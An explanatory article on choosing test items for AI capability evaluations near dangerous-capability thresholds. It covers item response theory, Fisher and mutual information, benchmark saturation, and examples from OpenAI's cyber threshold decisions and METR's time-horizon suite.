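# Choosing Test Items That Stay Informative Near a Capability Threshold

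## Test items, success rates and capability thresholds

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do. The model attempts a set of questions or tasks, usually called a suite or a benchmark, and the evaluators turn the results into a score. Some evaluations are used to compare models, while others are used to decide whether a model has become able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, in which case its developer should add safeguards or hold it back.

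On many tasks, the model tends to either succeed every time or fail every time. Running these tasks again costs money and seems to teach evaluators nothing, so they drop such tasks, replace them or score them differently. Whether they should depends on what the evaluation is for.

### Items, attempts and success probabilities

An item is one question or task in an evaluation. An attempt is one run of a model on one item, and it either succeeds or fails unless stated otherwise. An attempt is a single answer on a multiple-choice question, but it may be a long chain of actions on an agentic task, where the model uses tools such as a web browser or a command line.

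The success probability, p, is the true chance that a given model, in a given set-up, succeeds on an item in one attempt. The definition includes the set-up because a better harness (the software that passes instructions to the model and carries out its actions) can give the same model a different p on the same item. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise studies a fixed configuration of model, harness and environment. Evaluators can't observe p directly. They have only the observed success rate, which is successes divided by attempts, and three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a p of 0.2 or of 0.45.

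A language model's output depends partly on chance. The model produces text one piece (token) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, from which the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest, so in theory the same input always yields the same output, but the hardware that runs large models introduces small variations that can change the output. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that use the web, describes how one different token leads to a different sequence of actions, which may or may not succeed in the same interface.

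*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 120 evaluation runs, ten for each combination of configuration and harness. The share of tasks solved differed between identical runs, and setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the spread. Results on single items vary more than totals do. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, two sets of first attempts by the same model at temperature 0 had different outcomes on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). For another model, the figure was 104 of 820. Two runs can have nearly the same total and still differ on many items, because some tasks change from failure to success while others change from success to failure.

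Models also differ in how consistent their results are. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that, on the same 50 repeated tasks, the share with varying results ranged from 18% for the most consistent model to 46% for the least consistent. In a related analysis of five-run sequences, only 12 of the 24 tasks that passed at least once passed every time. So p depends on both the model and the item, and an item that one model passes half the time may produce the same result every time with another.

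The same item can also look solved or nearly impossible depending on how an evaluator summarizes repeated attempts. One common measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A stricter measure is the probability that all k succeed. If attempts are independent and each has a 60% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 99.99%, while the chance of ten successes is 0.6%.

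### Thresholds and the argument from failure

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires a decision or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets two such thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it.

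Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) of all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out novel attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so this wording may change, but OpenAI was still applying both conditions in September.

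Evaluators can't test a model on every hardened system in the world, so they use a suite of items to represent the threshold. If the model fails them, evaluators may conclude that it is below the threshold, which is called a rule-out. This conclusion depends on three premises. First, a model at the threshold would succeed on at least some of the items. Second, the evaluators' elicitation was good, meaning that their prompting, tools, attempts and training brought out the model's best performance. Third, they made enough attempts for a success to show up if the model was capable of one. If any of these premises is false, the failures are weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. For instance, if the items are harder than the dangerous activity itself, a model could fail them all and still be dangerous.

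Success on test items is weaker evidence about a capability threshold than failure, because the items are usually simpler than the real activity. A model that solves them may or may not be over the threshold, but the evaluator can no longer rule out that it is, and that alone can be enough to force a decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, after further benchmarks and expert-led assessments, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the threshold.

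### A suite of 20 items

Suppose a suite has 20 items and each model attempts every item 10 times. Model A solves 8 items on every attempt, fails 10 on every attempt, and has mixed results on the remaining 2. Model B is slightly better. These invented numbers follow a familiar pattern.

| Successes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 8 easy items (80 attempts) | 80 | 80 |
| 10 hard items (100 attempts) | 0 | 0 |
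| Mixed item 1 (10 attempts) | 6 | 8 |
| Mixed item 2 (10 attempts) | 3 | 5 |
| Total (200 attempts) | 89 (44.5%) | 93 (46.5%) |

The two mixed items account for the entire difference of two percentage points. As long as results on the other 18 items stay the same, every model will score between 40% and 50%. A score in the middle of the scale therefore doesn't prove that a suite is sensitive.

If we treat the observed rates as the true success probabilities, chance variation in the attempts gives the two-point difference a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 1.5 points. The evaluator therefore cannot safely say that B is better. Removing the uniform items and comparing only the mixed ones does not help, because the gap and its standard error both grow tenfold, to 20 points (45% against 65%) and about 15 points respectively.

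Dropping the uniform items frees 180 attempts per model. If the evaluator uses them on the two mixed items, so that each gets 100 attempts, the standard error falls below 5 points and a 20-point gap becomes hard to attribute to chance. Two items are a narrow basis for judging general ability, so new items of similar difficulty would be more useful than many more repeats of these two. The main reason to drop uniform items is to use their attempts elsewhere. Fisher information measures how precisely an outcome locates ability, and items with nearly certain outcomes usually have very little of it.

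Suppose B had also succeeded in one of ten attempts at a hard item. Its score would rise by half a percentage point, which is well within the noise. But if that item required a working attack on a hardened system, the single success might matter more than all the other results in the table.

### Uniform for whom?

An item has a uniform outcome when every recorded attempt at it ended the same way. It is easy to lose track of whose attempts were recorded.

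The attempts may all come from one model on one item, like model A's ten failures on a hard item. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software tasks with graded scores between 0 and 1, shows that some models' scores vary more between runs than others'. On one expense reimbursement task, Doubao scored 0.10 in all three of its runs, while Qwen scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, and Gemini scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao's identical scores reflect something about Doubao, and an evaluator who removed the task because of them would lose a task on which other models' scores still varied.

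An item cannot help rank models that all get the same result on it. This is different from each model getting consistent results over repeated attempts. If model A always fails an item and model B always solves it, each model is consistent, but the item separates them perfectly. Conversely, an item that every model solves half the time gives mixed results for each model but doesn't help rank them. A new model may get a different result, so an item that every model has failed so far may be the first to detect a new ability. Such an item may also be broken. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

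Finally, one model may get the same result on every item in a suite. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. A perfect score sets only a lower limit on a model's ability. OpenAI then built a newer set of 20 vulnerabilities, though the reason it gave was contamination, the worry that test material had entered the training data. On the newer set, Astra achieved code execution much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

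### Floor, ceiling and saturation

A ceiling effect is a loss of sensitivity because nearly all scores sit at the top of the scale, and a floor effect is the same loss at the bottom. Both are equally bad for comparing models. But a rule-out, which argues that a model lacks a capability, relies on a score at the floor. If the score is at the ceiling, the test can no longer support that argument, as Anthropic has found when its own models saturated rule-out tests.

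Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues defined saturation in a way they could apply across 60 text-based benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their performance approaches the highest level the benchmark seems to permit. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated, and later models may still score higher. In their conference slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that later resolved.

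To measure saturation they take the scores of the best and the fifth-best model, s₁ and s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and the saturation index is S = exp(−R²).

A gap of zero gives an index of 1, and a gap that is large compared with the noise gives an index near 0. Benchmarks with an index of at least 0.7 count as highly saturated, and those with at least 0.9 count as very highly saturated. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were at least highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

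The count of 29 deserves some caution, because it depends heavily on how one computes the standard error. Benchmarks in the sample range from a few items to hundreds of thousands, and Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of items with its square root to keep the largest from dominating. For a benchmark of 400 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the formula therefore uses 20 items and gives an index of 0.86, which is high. With all 400 items, the index would be 0.05, which is low. The ranking of benchmarks is much more robust than the count. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items in a sensitivity check, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks remained in the same category.

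The index also does not account for how close scores are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that five models bunched at 10% can receive as high a value as five bunched at 95%, so some of the 29 may have stagnated without meeting the full definition of saturation. This limitation is more important for anyone concerned with a threshold, because the index would be the same whether top models bunched near the floor were far below a dangerous level or just short of it.

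Benchmark age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those released in the past 24 months to 54.5% among those older than 60 months, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of items. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

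### Which uniform items can go

All 18 uniform items in the invented suite can be dropped if the goal is only to rank models A and B. Ruling out a capability is different, because the failures on the ten hard items are the evidence that the model is below the threshold, and even ten failures on each item are consistent with a success probability somewhat above zero. The eight easy items are also useful, since a sudden failure on one of them may be the first sign of a broken tool or a careless set-up. An evaluator who wants a shorter suite therefore has to know which uniform items can be removed without changing the decision, and what evidence would be lost by removing the others.

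## How much a single item reveals about ability

The formula for an item's Fisher information comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that predict success on an item from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. Researchers developed the theory for exams taken by people, and several groups now apply it to language models.

### From ability to success probability

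The simplest version places the test-taker and the item on one shared scale. The test-taker has an ability, θ (theta), the item has a difficulty, b, and the success probability depends only on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Georg Rasch published this formula, now called the Rasch model, in 1960. When ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5. A language model one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, one three units above succeeds 95% of the time, and one three units below succeeds 5% of the time. The curve approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 2.7.

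In the Rasch model, success probability rises equally steeply for every item. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, describes a more general version in which each item also has a discrimination, a, which sets how steep the rise is. Apart from a scaling constant, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Birnbaum asked whether real items differ in discrimination, and data from five language tests taken by 3,805 people suggested that they do. The correlation between success on an item and the score on the whole test ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67, even without the top and bottom 5% of items, and sampling error was far too small to explain the spread. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applied the version with discrimination to language models, estimating a and b from the results of 102 earlier models. Many of the items with low discrimination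 had wrong answer keys.

### Fisher information

The statistician R. A. Fisher defined information as the reciprocal of the variance with which one can estimate a quantity, as Baker and Kim (2017) explain in *The Information Function*. More information therefore means a more precise estimate. For a test score, Birnbaum computes it by squaring the rate at which the expected score rises with ability and dividing by the variance of the score. On a single item scored 0 or 1, the expected score is p and the variance is p(1 − p), so:

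I(θ) = (slope of p at θ)² / (p(1 − p))

An item is informative if a small change in ability changes the expected result a lot compared with the noise. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the item's information I is the squared slope of p with respect to ability, divided by the variance of the result, p(1 − p). In the Rasch model, the slope is p(1 − p), so I = p(1 − p). With a discrimination parameter a, the slope is a·p(1 − p), so I = a²p(1 − p). In both models, an item's information is largest when p is 0.5.

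Information adds up over independent items. The variance of an unbiased estimate of ability can't be lower than 1 divided by the total information, a limit called the Cramér–Rao bound. In practice, evaluators take the standard error to be roughly 1/√(total information). In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) use the Cramér–Rao bound to choose items.

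To locate ability within a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes a total of 4. A standard error of that size is still fairly loose: if the estimate is level with an item's difficulty, one standard error either way corresponds to success probabilities of 38% and 62%. The number of items it takes depends heavily on p:

| Success probability | Gap θ − b | Information per item | Items for a standard error of 0.5 |
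|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.09 | about 44 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | about 404 |
| 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 | about 4,000 |

In the last two rows, almost all the precision comes from a few unexpected results. A model with a p of 0.99 will fail about 4 of 404 items, and a model with a p of 0.001 will solve about 4 of 4,000. Most of the testing effort goes into waiting for these results.

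The same arithmetic applies to model A in the invented suite of 20 items. This example assumes that the evaluator knows the item difficulties and that the model's true success probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3 on the two mixed items, 0.001 on each hard item and 0.999 on each easy one. The 20 attempts at the mixed items contribute 4.5 units of information, and the other 180 contribute 0.18. Leaving out those 180 attempts would raise the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.47.

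### When every attempt fails

The usual estimate of ability is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes the observed results most probable. When a model solves some items and fails others, this value is a compromise, because a high θ makes the failures improbable and a low θ makes the successes improbable.

If the model fails every item, the estimate of θ goes to minus infinity. The probability of each failure, 1 − p, keeps rising as θ falls, and so does the product of these probabilities, so any value of θ fits worse than a lower one. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* illustrates this with an invented test-taker who fails both items of a two-item test. Similarly, a perfect score sends the estimate to plus infinity.

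To get a finite answer, the evaluator can add a prior, which states how plausible each ability was before the test. Suppose someone fails ten Rasch items of difficulty 0. With a normal (bell-shaped) prior centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable ability is −1.6, which implies a 16% chance of success on another such item. Widening the standard deviation to 2 changes these figures to −2.6 and 7%. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* (Wright, 1998) lists several other remedies, including treating a score of zero as half a point, which gives −2.9 and 5% for the same ten failures.

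A run of failures still sets an upper limit on ability, and the limit tightens as failures accumulate. With the narrower prior, 100 failures instead of 10 would lower the estimate from −1.6 to −3.4. But failures alone don't show how far below the limit the model's ability lies.

Wright's remedies all assume that the test was chosen to suit the person, so a score of zero means an ability only slightly below the test's range. That assumption is reasonable for a school exam but less so for a dangerous-capability suite, which evaluators may have built to be well beyond the model's ability. Krumdick and colleagues take their prior from the abilities of the models they used to fit the items. This has a similar effect, because the estimate for a new model with few results starts close to the average of the old ones. The prior keeps estimates stable when there are few items, but it shouldn't count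 as evidence that a new model resembles earlier ones.

### The argument for dropping uniform items

The case against uniform items has three premises:

1. A certain outcome has no variance.
2. Information is proportional to variance.
3. Evaluators can drop an item that carries no information.

A uniform record doesn't establish that the outcome was certain, so the variance, p(1 − p), may not be zero. It is zero only when p is 0 or 1.

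Mixed results don't guarantee that an item is informative. In Birnbaum's definition of information, the variance is in the denominator, so noise reduces information. The variance moves to the numerator only because of the particular shape of the Rasch curve and its relatives. On a multiple-choice question with four options, weak models that guess at random all succeed about 25% of the time. Their results vary a lot but don't show which model is more able, because the curve is flat at their ability level.

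Graded scores break the link in the opposite direction. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, studied scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, such as ratings of a summary. If μ is the expected score and k is a measure of noise, the information in their formula is:

I = μ(1 − μ)/k + (1 − 2μ)²/2

As μ approaches 0 or 1, the first term approaches 0 and the second approaches 0.5. The second term arises because Balkır and colleagues assume that both the average and the spread of scores depend on ability. They omit it when choosing items because including it would not change the order of preference for eight of the nine combinations of dataset and metric they tested.

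The first two premises hold for items scored as success or failure, with no guessing and a fixed discrimination. The third is a problem because Fisher information describes an item only near one ability level, and an item that carries almost none there may carry a lot at another level. Hofmann and colleagues simulated this for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, by moving a model's ability steadily from −7 to +7 over 50 stages of training. The most informative items were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end, so keeping only those that were most informative early on would have discarded the ones needed later.

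### A steep item at the threshold

Discrimination makes the problem much sharper. Raising a increases the information at the item's own difficulty, where it equals a²/4, but also confines that information to a narrower range:

| Discrimination a | Information at θ = b | One unit away | Two units away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 25 | 0.005 | 0.0000002 |

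If an item has a discrimination of 10 and its difficulty equals a capability threshold, then according to the formula, an evaluator would need about 880 such items to estimate the ability of a model one unit below the threshold with a standard error of 0.5. Yet that model has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of solving the item, and a model one unit above the threshold has the same chance of failing it, so one attempt is enough to tell the two models apart.

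These answers are consistent because the item is excellent for determining whether the model is below the threshold but almost useless for determining how far below it is. A capability decision usually depends on whether the model is below the threshold. *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"* likewise treats a test's discriminating power for a specified decision about a specified person as the basic concept of test theory.

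Birnbaum considers the limiting case of an infinitely steep item, which people always fail if their ability is below its difficulty and always pass otherwise. Its Fisher information is zero everywhere except at the difficulty itself. Birnbaum nevertheless calls the result "perfect scaling", because a set of such items at different difficulties puts people in order without error. The psychologist Louis Guttman had built a theory of attitude measurement on items of this kind.

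Setting aside records that contain only successes or only failures can eliminate a whole data set, even one that ranks the models perfectly. Linacre's *Extreme scores* describes how Winsteps, a program for fitting the Rasch model, sets aside any person or item with such a record while it estimates the rest. Suppose three models attempt two infinitely steep items. The weakest model fails both, the middle one solves only the easier item, and the strongest solves both. Winsteps sets aside the weakest and strongest models. Each item then has only the middle model's result, so Winsteps drops both items too and reports that it cannot estimate anything.

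Some steep items are still redundant. Ledyard Tucker pointed out in 1946 that if all items are perfectly reliable and equally difficult, a person who passes one will pass them all, so the only possible scores are zero and full marks. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) describes this as a case where greater reliability makes a test worse at measuring ability. An evaluator making a single yes-or-no decision wants this split, but one of these items would produce it and the others add no information.

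Real items are not this steep, and consistent results don't prove that an item is close to it. On a steep item, weaker models fail and stronger models succeed. Each model might always pass or always fail a question about an obscure file format because some models have seen the format and others have not. If weaker models solve it while stronger ones fail, the item provides little information about general ability. To tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to compare models on both sides of the threshold rather than give one model more attempts.

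### Fisher information and mutual information

A different measure, mutual information, captures what the steep item is good for. It is the average amount by which learning the outcome reduces uncertainty about ability, taken over all the abilities that the evaluator considers plausible. For an outcome that occurs with probability q, the uncertainty (entropy) in bits is:

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

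This is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. The mutual information between outcome and ability is:

H(outcome) − average H(outcome, given the ability)

The first term is how unsure the evaluator is about the result before the attempt. The second is how unsure they would still be if they knew the model's ability. An item is valuable if the evaluator can't easily predict the result now but could if they knew the model's ability.

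Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be one unit above or one unit below the threshold. Both items below have their difficulty at the threshold:

| | Ordinary item (a = 1) | Steep item (a = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, one unit below | 27% | 0.005% |
| Chance of success, one unit above | 73% | 99.995% |
| Fisher information at either ability | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.16 | 0.999 |

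The ordinary item has about 43 times as much Fisher information as the steep item, but the steep item has about six times as much mutual information, close to the maximum of 1 bit for any item with two outcomes.

Mutual information can still justify dropping an item, because it depends on what the evaluator already believes. An infinitely steep item at the threshold yields 1 bit if the evaluator thinks the model has a 50% chance of being above the threshold, 0.47 bits if they think the chance is 10%, and 0.08 bits if they think it is 1%. If no plausible ability would lead to a success, the item yields nothing, because the evaluator can already predict the failure. But mutual information doesn't account for the stakes, and 0.08 bits about a dangerous capability may matter more than a full bit about a harmless one.

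Adaptive tests choose each item based on earlier results. Chang and Ying (1996), in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, argued that Fisher information can be an inefficient guide early in such a test, when the estimated ability may be far from the true one. They recommended a global measure, at least at first. Kullback–Leibler information measures how differently an item behaves at two chosen abilities. *Item Selection in Adaptive Testing with the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1998) presents it as better suited than Fisher information to tests that sort people into categories.

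The practical gain from using a criterion other than Fisher information may be small. *Effects of Item-Selection Criteria on Classification Testing* (2000) found that, in simulated classification tests, Fisher information, Kullback–Leibler information and a third criterion led to very similar test lengths and proportions of correct decisions. The steep item proves that an item with low Fisher information can still be useful, but not that relying on Fisher information will often mislead evaluators who have an ordinary pool of items.

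### Information is itself an estimate

So far we have assumed that the item's difficulty is known. In practice, evaluators estimate it from other models' results, and any error in the estimate carries over into the calculated information. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, examined how much this matters, using results from 12 language models on 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The formula was extended to allow for guessing and for items that even the best models sometimes fail.

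Mandujano Reyes first used the single best estimate of each item's difficulty to count the items with information below 0.0001 at five levels of ability. He then allowed for uncertainty by averaging each item's information over many plausible difficulties.

| Position in the range of abilities | Near-zero items, single best estimate | Near-zero items, averaged over difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 70.2% | 9.3% |
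| 25th percentile | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Highest | 88.0% | 6.5% |

Judged by the single best estimates, most items look useless for measuring the weakest and strongest models. This is because, in the formulas above, the predicted success probability flattens out when a model's ability is far from an item's difficulty, and the information falls toward zero.

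Averaging information over the possible difficulties has a large effect because information rises quickly as the gap narrows. An item with a discrimination of 2 and an estimated difficulty six units above the model has an information of about 0.00002. If the difficulty is equally likely to be three, six or nine units above, the average information is 0.0033, more than a hundred times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the three-unit case, where the item is easier than estimated.

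Rescued items can still be a poor use of an attempt. An evaluator would need 40,000 items at the threshold of 0.0001 information to reach a standard error of 0.5. But the averages show that many items look worthless only if one trusts the difficulty estimate completely. The two methods can also identify different items as best. Their rankings had a correlation of +0.28 at the 25th percentile of ability and −0.40 at the 75th.

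The averaging accounts for uncertainty in an item's difficulty but not in its discrimination. Mandujano Reyes held discrimination fixed because varying both made the predictions worse. The typical gap between predicted and actual success rates was 0.18 to 0.26 when both varied, compared with about 0.08 when only difficulty did. The method therefore makes no adjustment for a steep item whose true discrimination is unknown.

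It is also unclear whether the better estimates lead to better suites. Mandujano Reyes used each method to pick between 50 and 1,000 items, then checked how well the subset reproduced the full set's ranking of the 12 models. Averaged information beat the single estimate in 8 of 10 comparisons, but neither reliably beat random selection. He attributes this to the target ranking, which came from the same fitted formula and could be recovered from almost any reasonable subset. A ranking from an outside source would be a harder test.

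The number of models may be a more basic limitation. With 12 models, each item's difficulty is estimated from at most 12 outcomes. If all 12 models failed an item, those failures can't show whether it is slightly or vastly too hard for them, just as a model's failures on every item can't show how weak it is. The item's calculated information may then be nearly zero because of which models attempted it, even if the item would be useful for testing the next model.

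## Placing items at the threshold instead of at the model's level

A Rasch item measures a model most precisely when the model solves it about half the time. An evaluator who chooses items on this basis gets a suite matched to the model's current ability. But a capability decision depends on precision at the threshold, which may be well above that ability, and items that are sensitive at one level can be nearly useless at the other.

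### Forty items at three difficulties

Suppose a capability threshold lies at θ = 2 and an evaluator can run 40 equally difficult Rasch items, each attempted once. The table shows the expected number of successes for models at four ability levels.

| Difficulty of all 40 items | θ = 0 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 | θ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 20.0 | 32.7 | 35.2 | 37.0 |
| b = 1 | 10.8 | 24.9 | 29.2 | 32.7 |
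| b = 2 | 4.8 | 15.1 | 20.0 | 24.9 |

If the model is already close to the threshold, the evaluator has to tell an ability of 1.5 from one of 2.5. Items at the threshold (b = 2) give about 15 successes at the lower ability and 25 at the higher. Items at b = 0 give about 33 and 37, a gap less than half as wide. Scores on the easy items vary less by chance, but not by enough to make up for the smaller gap. If the two abilities are equally likely and the evaluator picks the best cut-off score, the threshold items lead to the wrong answer about 6% of the time and the easy items about 15%.

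If a model may be well below the threshold, the evaluator might instead want to tell θ = 0 from θ = 2. Items halfway between the two (b = 1) are then best, with a difference of about 18 expected successes between the two ability levels, compared with 15 for either of the other suites. The advantage is modest, because with 40 items the evaluator would get the right answer nearly every time with any of the three suites. Even with ten items, the error rate is about 6.5% for the halfway items and 8% for the others.

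An evaluator who wanted to measure a model at θ = 0 as precisely as possible would choose b = 0, where each item provides 0.25 units of Fisher information, compared with 0.10 at b = 2. That suite works well until a successor reaches 1.5 and solves 33 of the 40 items, which leaves little room to measure the step across the threshold. On the suite at b = 2, the model at θ = 0 fails about 35 of the 40 items. Those failures are strong evidence that it is below the threshold, because a model exactly at the threshold would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of solving five or fewer. Items that a model mostly fails today may therefore be the ones needed to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

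Putting every item at the threshold also has a drawback. The expected score would be 0.3 items out of 40 for a model at θ = −3 and 0.04 for a model at θ = −5, so evaluators couldn't distinguish between the two. They would learn that both models are far from the threshold, but not whether one model generation is closer to it than the last.

### When tests thin out beyond some severity

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this trade-off mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, y, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. An AI system has a true level, y_t, which rises as developers improve the system. The test-sensitivity function, r(y), is the rate at which tests detect that a system can reach severity y, and it is higher where evaluators have more good tests. The model assumes no false alarms, so tests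 never detect a severity above the system's true level.

Their estimator, ŷ, is the most severe danger that the tests detect. It can't exceed the true level, so it is a lower limit on how dangerous the system is. The probability that it comes out no higher than some level x is:

P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t

This is the probability that every test between x and the true level misses. If r equals k everywhere, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average, so doubling the sensitivity of the tests halves the bias.

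The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold, y\*, follows from the same formula:

P(ŷ ≥ y\*) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y\* to y_t

The integral starts at the threshold, so only sensitivity beyond that point counts. Tests of milder dangers keep the estimate accurate while the system is below the threshold, but they don't help detect when the system crosses it.

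Bova and colleagues compare a strong test suite with a weak one that has a quarter of its detection rate, and set the threshold at severity 5. Rates of 2 and 0.5 per unit of severity reproduce their results. If the rates are constant, the weak suite has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing by the time the system reaches severity 10, and the strong suite almost never misses it. They then lower both rates to 0.1 beyond severity 6, as if the evaluators had lacked the resources to build harder tests. The chance of a miss rises to about 10% for the strong suite and 40% for the weak one. Without the tests between severities 5 and 6, either suite would miss the crossing 67% of the time.

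If the threshold lies beyond the drop, the quality of the easier tests no longer matters. With a threshold at 8, both suites miss the crossing 82% of the time. The bias also grows. When the system's true level is 10, there is a 67% chance that no test beyond severity 6 detects anything, which leaves the estimate at 6 or lower.

Concentrating the tests at the top also causes a problem. When Bova and colleagues reversed the rates, so that testing was sparse up to severity 6 and dense afterwards, the estimate was far too low when the system reached the threshold. The strong suite's estimate then recovered quickly, but the suite detected the crossing about one unit of progress later than with dense tests throughout. They recommend splitting investment between tests of severe dangers and tests near the current estimated frontier, which agrees with the 40-item example.

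They describe their numbers as purely illustrative, and r(y) would be hard to estimate for a real suite. They also leave an estimator of what a system cannot do to future work, although a rule-out needs one. The miss rates still show how much a clean result should lower the estimated probability that a system has crossed the threshold. Suppose an evaluator puts that probability at 20% before the tests detect nothing beyond the threshold. It then falls to about 2% if the miss rate is 10%, to 9% if the miss rate is 40%, and only to 17% if the miss rate is 80%. These figures are optimistic because the miss rates assume that the system has reached severity 10. If its true level is 5.5, half a unit past the threshold, even the strong suite misses the crossing 37% of the time.

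### METR's time-horizon suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has documented in detail how one of its own test suites ran short of hard tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks and measured or estimated how long skilled people take to complete each. The shortest tasks are single steps, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). In one 8-hour task, the model must rewrite a tool for testing financial trades to run 30 times faster.

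They then let AI models attempt each task about eight times and fitted a curve for each model:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This is the item response theory curve with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that the slope varies by model instead of by item.

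The more important difference is that METR bases difficulty on human completion times instead of other models' results. It can therefore place a task on the scale before any model solves it, which is useful for a suite that has to include tasks current models can't solve.

However, the time a task takes humans is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

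A model also won't necessarily solve a task half the time just because the task's length matches the model's horizon. METR's regularly updated results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest.

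### More long tasks, and still too few

In January 2026, METR released a larger version of the suite. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228, and increased the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. The additional long tasks narrowed the confidence intervals for strong models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

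METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR later calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Adding the new tasks also changed the estimated horizons of existing models. Those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time of horizons fell from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Evaluators who add harder items to keep a suite sensitive should expect earlier results to change.

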